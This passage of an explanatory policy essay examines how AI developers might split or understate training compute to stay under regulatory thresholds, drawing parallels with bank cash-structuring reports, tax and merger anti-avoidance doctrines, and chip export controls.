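Ratzlaf had no duty to report anything. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Treasury could have required everyone involved in a cash transaction to report it, but the Treasury's regulation puts the duty on the bank alone. A money launderer is unlikely to report his own transactions, whereas a bank earns little from concealing one customer's transactions and can lose a great deal. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, and the companies it fined included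 TD Bank, the cash-transport firm Brink's and a casino.

Reporting also costs a bank less than watching for cash would cost the government, because the bank already counts each deposit before crediting the account and checks who its customers are. Customers can't easily avoid reporting by taking their cash elsewhere, because car dealers and other ordinary businesses must also report cash payments above $10,000. Such businesses filed 420,400 of these reports in 2025.

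All this raises p, the chance of detection in the builder's sum, without requiring an inspector at every counter. Detection is weakest when a customer uses several banks. Ratzlaf bought each cheque from a different bank, so no single bank could have added them up. Banks are now allowed to share information about suspected laundering, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. Otherwise, linking accounts at different banks depends largely on FinCEN, which keeps all the reports in one database that investigators can search.

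### Cloud companies in the bank's place

A cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer is in a similar position to the bank. It is not the one trying to stay below the compute threshold, it measures each customer's use in order to send a bill, and it knows who pays. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine whether cloud companies could detect compute structuring, which means splitting or disguising computing work in order to avoid a compute-based rule. They conclude that this is probably feasible if five assumptions hold:

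1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
2. These companies can record how many chips a job uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the machines, without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They check their customers' identities.
4. They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months, because a slower one would be out of date.

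Cloud companies already collect most of the information described in the second assumption, which they use for billing and maintenance. The fourth assumption is only partly true today. Seferis and Fist think fulfilling it is technically easy but politically hard, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

The paper describes three kinds of compute structuring. A developer can divide training into successive jobs, run parts of it at the same time in different accounts, or disguise it as other work, such as a climate simulation.

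To detect a divided training run, the cloud company would first compare every large job with three limits: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two counts as possible training, and the company can ignore a job only if it is below all three. The limit on total operations has to be well under the legal threshold, or the company would ignore the parts of a divided run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

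The company would then add up each customer's remaining jobs. If a customer ran four jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations one after another, each would be below 10²⁶, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the company would flag the customer for inspection. It would also add together jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data. The total would not reset every morning, unlike the total for the café owner's deposits.

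The company would also check speed, flagging any customer whose combined jobs run fast enough to produce a frontier model within three or four years. For 10²⁶ operations in three years, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly what 2,600 chips can sustain at 4 × 10¹⁴ each. A developer could stay below that rate only by taking more than three years, and Seferis and Fist would count that as a success because the rest of the field would have moved on.

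At the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the same calculation gives about 260 chips, and many universities and ordinary companies may rent that many. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs. They assume that unnecessary inspections would not cost much, because so few companies can pay for frontier training. This assumption is more convincing at 10²⁶ than at 10²⁵.

They also argue that a developer can add fake activity to disguise a training job but can't remove the operations that training needs, so the job would still exceed the limits. Their method could fail if developers learned to spread frontier training over many small sites that exchange almost no data. They considered this technique unproven at that scale.

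The paper analyzes the method but does not test it on a cloud company's records. It notes that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training, so the paper cannot establish how often the method would flag a weather forecast or miss a large model. Even a correct flag leads only to an inspection, and an inspector who can't read the code or data may have trouble telling what a job was for. Chips that could prove what they had computed would help, but the paper cites an estimate that adding this technology would take two to four years.

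The method is also only as reliable as the third assumption, because it adds up jobs by customer. Two sister companies with separate accounts count as two customers unless the cloud company knows who owns them. Ash, Birch and Cedar, the firms that modified a model in turn, would count as three customers even if they had agreed on the whole chain beforehand. A cloud company would need to know about ownership and agreements as well as names, and the law would have to specify which of these connections make separate customers count as one.

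Computing work can also be divided for innocent reasons. Long training runs stop when chips fail and resume from saved weights, and a developer who can't get enough chips from one cloud company may rent the rest from another. An inspector who treated every divided job as evasion would repeat the IRS's mistake with the restaurants.

### Checking a declared number

Regulators also have to deal with developers who admit to training a model but report too little compute. Erben and colleagues describe several checks the EU could use, but don't recommend any one scheme. The simplest is to compare the developer's hardware-based estimate of compute with the parameter-based one. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check would catch a gross error but not a developer who underreported the total by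 20% to get below 10²⁵.

Energy use provides a third estimate. The 8,000 chips in the earlier example would use about 7.7 gigawatt-hours over 40 days if each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt. If the developer's environmental records showed 15 gigawatt-hours for training the same model, the regulator could ask what the rest was for. But the developer supplies all these figures, and a false account would pass if its numbers were consistent.

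Cloud records are harder for a developer to falsify because another company keeps them. They show how much computing power a customer had and what kind of work the customer probably did with it, but they give only an upper limit on a model's training compute. A developer might rent enough chips for 3 × 10²⁵ operations, declare that it used 9 × 10²⁴ to train a model, and say the remaining 70% went on research and on running older models for users. That could well be true, and much of the research would not count under the Commission's guidelines.

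Identifying customers helps regulators find models that nobody has declared. A cloud company would tell the regulator who rents more than a certain amount of computing power, and the regulator could compare those names with the developers that have notified it of a model. Erben and colleagues suggest that the company could also record a customer's corporate structure, ultimate owners and intended use of the chips. This would fill part of the gap in Seferis and Fist's method, since the records would show that sister companies have the same owner.

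A regulator can also estimate compute from a model's test scores, as Epoch AI did for some Claude models. If a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations but its model performs like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵, the regulator would have reason to look more closely. The same mismatch could appear if the developer had become more efficient, as McCandlish described Anthropic, so test scores would be weak evidence for a fine, though they can help inspectors decide where to look first.

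Employees may know things that are not in any of these records, such as why a developer divided a run or called a batch of data a failed experiment. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues propose adding secure channels for anonymous reports from staff at both developers and cloud companies. FinCEN goes further by offering rewards. It evaluated only 198 new tips and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 26 million reports, but an insider's tip may include an explanation that is missing from the records of thousands of deposits.

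### Developers with their own data centres

The comparison with banks fails when the developer owns the data centre. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so the company that holds the usage records also has a reason to understate them. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated.

Chip makers still know who bought their products, electricity companies know how much power a site uses, and a large data centre is visible from space. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a register of large computing clusters, with chip sellers disclosing their biggest sales. They regard satellite monitoring and similar methods as intrusive and perhaps best kept for developers suspected of persistent fraud. Electricity companies may not know a site's full power use, since some developers generate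 their own power, as xAI does with its gas turbines in Mississippi.

President Biden's executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size was exempt and could do the same work in about 58 days. A register would need a threshold less than a tenth as high to include every site that could train a model using 10²⁶ operations within a year. The regulator would still have to find out which of the operators able to train such a model had done so.

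Any one regulator has limited power over data centres in other countries. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either to enforce its law abroad or to make agreements with other governments. Financial regulators have had decades to build such arrangements. FinCEN belongs to a network of 182 national agencies. In the 2025 fiscal year, it received 1,131 requests for information from the network and sent 539. AI regulators would have to create a similar network, and a developer could still train models in a country that didn't join.

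Cloud customers also have a legitimate interest in secrecy. The size of a training run is valuable information to competitors, and some of the largest cloud companies compete with the developers who rent from them. Seferis and Fist would leave code and data out of the shared reports and replace customers' legal names with identifiers. This protects customers, but a regulator can't tell that two identifiers belong to sister companies unless somebody keeps a list of who is behind each one.

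A voluntary system would avoid some of these problems. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could ask their cloud company for records and submit them as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer whose model is just below the threshold, but it would do little to stop a dishonest one from submitting one cloud company's records and leaving out a second's.

### Who can demand the figures in late 2026

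The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws put their reporting duties on developers. None of them requires a cloud company to report its customers' large training jobs the way a bank reports large deposits. Biden's order, now revoked, called for American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models and to report the training to the Commerce Department.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to check the compute figure itself. Providers of general-purpose models must document how much computation and time training took, and its known or estimated energy use, even if training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can demand these documents and, if they are not enough, require access to the model and test it. It can question a provider that claims to be just under the threshold, but it relies largely on the provider's own records.

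American audits would miss that provider. Illinois's audits will apply only to large developers that have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold, and those in the proposed FRONTIER Act have a similar limit. An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan, but a company that says it has never trained a frontier model would not face an audit. California's law lets public bodies verify some of what developers say about risk, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes, but the state would first need a reason to think the law applied.

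The EU's documentation duty exempts providers of free and open-source models unless the model carries systemic risk, and training compute is the main figure for judging whether it does. Outsiders can count such a model's parameters because the weights are public, but they can't work out its training compute without knowing how much data the developer used.

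## General rules against avoidance

Even with complete records, a regulator can add together only the parts that an aggregation rule covers. If merger law counts back 180 days, a company can wait 181 days to buy a second factory. A gas company can drill 0.3 miles away when the limit is 0.25 miles, and three firms can each modify an AI model by slightly less than a third. Lawmakers could widen each limit, but people would then plan around the new one.

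Tax and competition law therefore also have general anti-avoidance rules, which let a court or an official apply the law as if the avoidance had not happened. A planning authority with this power could require an assessment of the builder's two 30-hectare applications even if no aggregation rule combined them. Such a rule can cover schemes its drafters did not foresee, but the builder can no longer tell whether an assessment is required just by measuring the land.

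A committee of the US House of Representatives defended this trade-off in 2010, in a passage that the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The committee thought that strict rules alone could not determine the right outcome for every transaction someone might devise, so courts also needed broader standards.

### A company that lived for six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell them and keep the proceeds herself. If her company had transferred the shares directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company on September 18. Three days later her old company transferred the shares to the new one, and on September 24 she dissolved the new company and took the shares. She sold them for $133,333 and reported a capital gain of $76,008, on which she owed much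 less tax.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a tax exemption for transfers made in a corporate reorganisation. Gregory's plan used a new company and met every part of the statutory definition. The Court agreed that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it asked whether her plan was "the thing which the statute intended". It held that a reorganisation had to reorganise a business. The new company never had any business, so Gregory owed tax as if she had received a dividend.

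Lawyers call this approach substance over form. Its weakness is that a judge has to know what the law intended. That was fairly easy in Gregory's case, because "reorganisation" has an ordinary meaning that her six-day company did not fit. A figure such as 50 hectares has no meaning beyond the number itself, so a court can look for the substance only in the words around it, such as "project", "source" or "model".

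### Joining the steps of a plan

American courts developed the step transaction doctrine to apply substance over form to plans with several steps. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who travels from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax. A court may ignore the stops at B and C when it determines the tax.

The courts use three tests, and a plan that meets any one of them counts as a single transaction, according to the Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999). Applied to the builder's two applications, they would look for different evidence:

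| Test | Question for the court | Evidence that would join the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Was the builder already bound to take the second step when taking the first? | A signed contract to build on all 60 hectares |
| End result | Did the builder intend the whole from the outset? | An early plan showing one estate |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the first step have been pointless without the second? | A road in the first half that serves only the second |

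The first test is the most predictable and the easiest to avoid, since the builder can delay signing anything. Courts seldom use it, and then mostly for steps that are years apart. The third test resembles the English planning test of functional interdependence and relies less on what the builder was thinking than the end-result test does.

The True family of Wyoming owned ranches and oil companies. Tax law let them deduct the cost of oil leases over time, but not the cost of ranchland. When they wanted a new ranch, one of their oil companies bought the land and swapped it for oil leases that belonged to another of their oil companies. The second company then passed the land to the family, who put it into their ranching business, as they had always intended. The first company could claim deductions for the leases as if they had cost as much as the land.

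The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the steps as a single transaction under both the end-result and the interdependence tests. The family admitted that they had meant the land for the ranching business from the start, and an oil company had no other reason to buy it. The family had a business reason for the route, because it let the parents pay a larger share of the price, but the court held that a business reason for one step did not prevent it from combining them all.

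A second scheme in the same case, in which two other family companies bought oil leases and passed them on to the family's producers, had a different result. The court sent the dispute back for trial because the companies might have been acting as ordinary lease brokers, who often don't know when they buy a lease which producer will take it. A plan that resembles normal business is therefore much harder to collapse, even when the same family is on both sides.

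Courts can also find these tests confusing. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit set aside a lower court's judgment over a tax loss of about $22.5 million. The lower court had said it was applying the end-result test, but it looked for intent only at the time of the final payment in 2011. It should have looked from the start of the plan, which the taxpayer dated to 2006 and 2007. One judge dissented because she thought the lower court had understood the law correctly.

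### Project Soy and the economic substance rule

In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance rule, another branch of substance over form, into the tax code. Where the rule is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects and the taxpayer has a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Before then, some courts had required both conditions and others had accepted either, according to the Tax Court in *Patel v. Commissioner*.

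Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, tested the rule with a plan it called Project Soy. The company was about to sell a Belgian business at a gain of $2.4 billion. Its advisers had found a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform, and over four days in December 2018 the group carried out three internal steps that created $4.8 billion in paper profits. In the fourth step it sold the business to its British parent. The paper profits let it treat the gain as a dividend and deduct all of it.

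The Treasury had issued a specific regulation to close the mismatch, but a trial court struck it down because the Treasury had not consulted the public first. That left the government with the general rule as its remaining defence. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps had no real economic effect and no substantial purpose except tax. But it argued that it had followed the code exactly, and that some steps were ordinary business transactions of a kind the rule does not cover.

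In April 2026 the Tenth Circuit rejected both arguments by two votes to one, ending the company's claim to a refund of nearly $110 million. The majority judged the four steps as one plan. It reasoned that otherwise advisers would protect any scheme by including a few ordinary transactions. A developer that divided a training run into routine-looking jobs would rely on much the same argument.

The judges disagreed about when the rule is relevant. The majority considered it relevant when taxpayers follow the letter of the code to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. In *Patel*, decided five months earlier, the Tax Court had held that relevance is a separate question, which judges must answer from older cases before they apply the two conditions. In August, the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Three judges dissented, arguing that the majority's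 approach left too much to the courts and the government.

### Abuse of rights in EU law

Under the EU doctrine of abuse of rights, nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends. The leading tax case is the European Court of Justice's *Case C-255/02* (2006), usually known as Halifax. Halifax was a British bank that wanted to build call centres. Banks charge no VAT on most of their services, so they can reclaim little of the VAT they pay. According to isurv's *Halifax plc v Customs & Excise Commissioners*, the bank placed several other parties and transactions between itself and the builder to recover the tax.

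The European Court of Justice accepted that these were real transactions, even if their sole purpose was to save tax. But the bank would lose the deduction if the transactions met two conditions, listed in the Court's press release. The tax advantage must be contrary to the purpose of the rules, even though the transactions formally comply with them, and objective factors must show that the essential aim was to obtain that advantage. The authorities would then tax the bank as if the abusive steps had not taken place.

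Courts found it hard to decide which borderline cases met this test. The Halifax judgment contrasted abuse with "normal commercial operations", a phrase that caused considerable confusion, according to Monckton Chambers' *C-103/09 Weald Leasing* (2012). In Weald Leasing, an insurance group spread its VAT bill over several years by leasing equipment instead of buying it. The Court held that leasing was not abusive in itself. Leasing Life concluded that ordinary deals on market terms should be safe even if they save tax, and noted that any correction may go no further than necessary to charge the right amount.

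The Court of Justice later applied the doctrine directly to a size threshold in UP CAFFE (2024). Croatia, like other EU countries, exempts small businesses from VAT. The Croatian authorities believed that a café's owners had moved the business to a new company to stay below the limit. The Court held that authorities must refuse the exemption if the new company was an abusive device, even when national law has no specific rule against such abuse. The owners had split the business by person and period, two of the elements that any size threshold depends on.

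### The double reasonableness test

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in the Finance Act 2013, is deliberately narrow. It applies only if obtaining a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. HMRC, the tax authority, must also show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. Lawyers call this double reasonableness. HMRC loses if a sensible person could defend the arrangement as reasonable, even if most people would not.

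The Act lists three matters to consider: whether the result fits the policy of the tax rules, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the plan exploits a shortcoming in the law. Before HMRC can cancel an advantage, it must ask an independent advisory panel for an opinion. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account.

The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that paid its directors in gold. The directors promised to pay an equal sum to a trust later, sold the gold almost at once and claimed they owed no income tax on it. The panel found this unreasonable. Nearly all its published opinions have favoured HMRC, but HMRC chooses which cases to send and has little reason to send weak ones, so the opinions are weak evidence of how the rule would apply to a borderline case.

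Because of this caution, the rule does not cover ordinary avoidance. A couple who divide a guest house into two businesses might well find a sensible adviser to defend the arrangement, and HMRC would then have to rely on its more specific power over separated businesses. If AI regulation used the same test, almost any developer with a plausible technical reason for dividing its work would probably escape the rule.

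### Two firms on one building site

Tax treaties contain a broader rule, the principal purpose test, which more than 100 countries and territories have agreed to through a multilateral convention. A company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. It can keep the benefit if it shows that doing so would fit the treaty's object and purpose. Unlike the British test, this one puts much of the burden of proof on the company.

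The treaties also have a size threshold measured in time. Under the model treaty of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, a country can tax a foreign builder's profits from a building site only if the work lasts more than 12 months. The OECD's guidance on the principal purpose test gives the example of a power plant that will take 22 months to build. The foreign builder splits the job into two 11-month contracts and gives the second to a new subsidiary, but the customer insists that the builder remain liable for both. Unless other facts show otherwise, the OECD considers it reasonable to conclude that the builder separated the contracts to avoid the tax.

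The OECD has also drafted a rule specifically against splitting contracts, which countries can add to their treaties. It adds together the time that closely related firms spend at the same site, if their activities there are connected and take place in different periods, and each firm spends more than 30 days there. Firms are closely related if one controls the other, they share a controller, or they have more than 50% common ownership.

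Suppose that Alder Construction works on a foreign site for ten months, from January to October, and that its parent also owns Beech Construction:

| Work by the second firm on the site | Time added? | Total for the 12-month threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Beech continues the same building for five months from November | Yes | 15 months |
| Beech continues the same building for 25 days in November | No, because it stays 30 days or less | 10 months |
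| Beech works beside Alder from June to October | No, because the periods are the same | 10 months |
| Beech spends five months on an unconnected job at the site | No | 10 months |
| An unrelated company finishes the building in five months | No | 10 months |

In the first case, the country can tax both firms, although neither was there for more than 12 months. Officials don't have to show that the firms meant to avoid tax. If Beech did all the electrical work and Alder did none, their parent company might have a good defence under the principal purpose test, but the activities could still count as connected under the splitting rule.

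The signs of connection suggested in the OECD guidance include whether the same customer signed both contracts, whether the second contract followed naturally from the first, and whether the same employees did the work. The firms know these facts when they sign, so the rule is more predictable than a test of purpose. But it has its own fixed limit, which Beech could stay under by keeping each visit to 29 days. Many countries have also declined to adopt the rule in the multilateral convention, some because they prefer to rely on the principal purpose test.

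### Anti-avoidance rules for mergers and platforms

American merger law has had a general rule against avoidance since 1978. Under section 801.90 of the merger-notification rules, the authorities disregard any transaction or device meant to avoid a report and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In the official example, two companies want to form a large joint venture. One sets up a shell company with $3,000 in assets and sells half of it to the other for $1,500. Both then put in the money for the venture. Each step alone is exempt, but the authorities would treat the steps together as the formation of one joint venture, which the companies must report.

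In 1996 Sara Lee, which then made Kiwi shoe polish, paid $3.1 million to settle a claim that it had structured its purchase of competing brands to avoid a report. Such cases are rare. The rule did not stop companies from fitting deals under the threshold, since it was in force throughout the period when Kepler and colleagues found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. The agencies may never see an unreported deal, and a buyer can usually give a business reason for an earnout or a lower price. To prove that the purpose was avoidance, the agencies need internal documents, and they must have a reason to demand them first.

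Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) is closer to what an AI threshold might need. The Act places special duties on large online platforms it calls "gatekeepers". The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets a financial test and has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to avoid these thresholds by dividing its services, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means. The Commission can demand information from a company it suspects of doing this, and can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

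The last two powers matter most because the Commission can ask for records before it can prove avoidance, and the split does not protect the company while the dispute continues.

Early disputes under the Act were mainly about how to count. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was really three browsers, for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version had enough users. The Commission treated them as one service because people use them for the same purpose. Because the counting rule defined a service sensibly, the Commission did not need to find that Apple had divided Safari to avoid the law. The anti-avoidance rule in Article 13 remains largely untested.

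### Unpredictable duties and heavy penalties

The main objection to general rules is that they make a size threshold less certain, because people can't tell in advance what the law requires of them. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) criticizes the Liberty Global ruling for giving no meaningful guidance. The dissenting judge warned that the ruling gave the government a "blank check" against transactions it dislikes, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation of Economic Substance*.

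The objection is stronger when a wrong guess is expensive, and the rules differ a good deal in this respect:

| Rule | What happens when it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US economic substance | The taxpayer loses the benefit | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% without adequate disclosure |
| EU abuse of rights | The authority ignores the abusive steps | None from the doctrine itself |
| UK general anti-abuse rule | HMRC cancels the advantage | 60% of the cancelled advantage, for plans since September 2016 |
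| Treaty principal purpose test | The company loses the treaty benefit | None in the treaty itself |
| US merger avoidance rule | The companies must report the deal | More than $50,000 for each day of violation |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | The Commission can designate the company | Up to 10% of global turnover for later breaches of gatekeeper duties |

The American tax penalty is the harshest for an honest mistake because it applies regardless of intent, as *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) explains. In Patel, a physician and spouse set up two small insurance companies to insure the physician's medical practices and deducted the premiums. The Tax Court found that the arrangement had no economic substance and upheld penalties under the rule for three tax years, at the higher rate for two of them, according to Bloomberg Tax's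 *U.S. Tax Court Upholds IRS Penalties on Microcaptive Insurance Scheme* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in a similar case in May 2026, the owner of a metal-coating business had to pay penalties of 40% of his unpaid tax.

The penalty is not automatic. In Patel, the IRS lost the economic-substance penalty for one year because its agent had not properly obtained a supervisor's approval. Taxpayers can also halve the rate, but only if they disclose the transaction when they file the return, as Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) notes. The lower rate gives them a reason to provide the information the authorities need to judge the arrangement.

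Advance rulings are another answer to the objection. A company describes its plan, and the regulator says beforehand how the law applies. The Federal Trade Commission's staff do this informally for mergers. But rulings are least available where the law is vaguest. The IRS generally refuses to rule on whether the economic substance rule is relevant to a transaction, and HMRC has no clearance procedure for the general anti-abuse rule. Officials dislike approving borderline plans, partly because advisers would use each approval to design the next scheme.

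Safe harbours, lists of arrangements that the rule will not touch, are quicker to use. The 2010 House committee report gave examples of basic business choices that the economic substance rule was not meant to disturb. The Tenth Circuit left open whether such a choice is exempt on its own, but would not let it protect a larger scheme. A safe harbour gives certainty only if courts accept it without looking further, but people can then plan around it as they do around any other fixed limit.

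Regulators can also correct an arrangement without punishing the people who made it. The Court of Justice held in Halifax that a finding of abuse leads only to repayment, because a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule had no special penalty until 2016. Correction without a penalty is fair to people who misjudged an uncertain rule, but it is a weaker deterrent.

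The builder's sum shows how much less. The assessment costs $400,000 (C) and splitting costs $60,000 (S). If the authority catches the split, the builder must now carry out the assessment as well as pay any penalty, so splitting pays when

S + p × (C + F) < C.

With no penalty, the builder gains from splitting unless the chance of detection, p, is at least 85%. A penalty of 40% of C lowers that figure to 61%, and a penalty of 60% lowers it to 53%. With a $2 million fine, a 14% chance of detection would be enough to remove the gain. A regulator that rarely detects splitting therefore needs either a heavy penalty, which makes an unclear rule seem unfair, or a way to detect much more splitting. Correction without a penalty works best where companies must already disclose their arrangements.

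### What the AI laws contain

The EU's AI Act, adopted only two years after the Digital Markets Act, has no counterpart to that law's Article 13. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that the AI Act's preamble mentions preventing circumvention. But that passage explains why the Act applies to some AI systems run from outside the EU whose outputs people use inside it, and it doesn't cover splitting training compute.

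Yew and colleagues studied what they call avoision, which is conduct that complies with the letter of the Act but runs against its intent and saves the company money. They say a developer could stay below 10²⁵ operations by using distillation or smaller but equally capable models. It could also spread training over many devices and plausibly claim not to know the total, so they recommend technical standards for counting operations. They note that no court had yet interpreted the Act and that some of these tactics may fail once one does.

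Abuse of rights could fill part of the gap, since the Court of Justice treats it as a general principle that applies without a specific clause. The provider whose model totals 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations if its training data is private, and 8 × 10²⁴ if the data is public, might put the data online for a single day and then remove it. It would be using an exclusion for shared data without really sharing any, and the timing would be good evidence of its aim. This could meet both conditions of the Halifax test. The Commission might not need the doctrine, though, because the exclusion comes from its own guidelines and it could say that data available for one day is not publicly accessible.

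Most cases would be harder. The doctrine stops people from claiming an advantage under EU law, but a developer below the threshold may argue that it is claiming no advantage and that the duty never applied to it. The café ruling helps the Commission because it treated staying under a size limit as an advantage. But that limit exempted small businesses from a tax that otherwise applied to everyone, while the AI Act's heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

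The parties would also dispute the developer's aim. Smaller runs and distillation save money, so a court might not accept that escaping the Act was the essential reason for them. Even if the Commission won, the reasoning in Halifax suggests that it could require the provider to meet its duties but would have difficulty fining the provider for the period before the ruling. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold may be a simpler route, since it depends on the model, not on anyone's purpose.

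None of the three American state laws appears to have a general anti-avoidance clause for its compute threshold. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest. It would have required courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged it to limit their liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The clause covered liability for violations and would not have added the companies' compute together.

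A state attorney general could still ask a court to look at the substance of a divided training run. The tax cases offer some support, but judges developed those doctrines for tax and may hesitate to extend them to a law that imposes penalties. Some appeals courts treated splitting cash deposits as lawful avoidance until Congress created the structuring offence, and a developer could cite that history in its defence.

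## When the measure stops tracking the risk, and what can back up a threshold

Anti-avoidance rules cannot help when the measured quantity no longer tracks the risk. A developer may then report an accurate figure below the threshold, without splitting or hiding anything, and still release a model as dangerous as those above it. American controls on chip exports ran into this problem within weeks, and compute thresholds are running into it more slowly.

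### Chips designed to fit an export limit

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a licence for a chip if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a link speed, or rate of data exchange with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so slow links should make a chip less useful to them.

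Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. About a month later the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had adapted its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under the 2022 rule? | Licence under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
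| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |

Like the builder who gives up five hectares, Nvidia made a real concession by slowing the links between chips. But the A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, and customers could work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, after its engineers reorganised the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other.

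On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department dropped link speed from the test. Any chip with a score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, as did any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and enough processing power per square millimetre. Officials added the density test to stop buyers from combining small chips, since three chips that score 1,600 have the same total processing power as one that scores 4,800.

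Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the new rule's lower limit of 2,400 for less dense chips. The rule did not measure memory speed, which matters a good deal when a finished model is generating text, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, but that summer it said it would grant licences.

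The Commerce Department could at least change its metric in a year, without a new statute, but it still can't easily tell what buyers do with the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume officials can stop buyers from combining weaker chips or renting restricted ones through the cloud, but provide no way to check whether buyers are doing either.

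### More capability from the same number of operations

Better training methods have a similar effect on compute thresholds, even when no one designs a model to stay below them. Suppose these methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 10²⁵ next year and 3.3 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is well below the EU threshold.

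Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047, reports that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and that 18 months later models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The small models may well have been weaker at tasks the benchmarks didn't cover.

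Developers have also moved more of their effort into post-training. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Since then, developers have used reasoning training, which improves a model's ability to work through problems, to get large gains from few operations. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it using less than 10% more compute:

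| Test | GPT-4o | o1 at its high setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think longer before it answered, so training alone does not explain it. But the writers thought spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

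DeepSeek published the figures for V3, so its models can be compared more exactly with the legal threshold. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek then used reasoning training to turn the base model into R1-Zero. This added about a fifth to the compute, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. The total was about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold.

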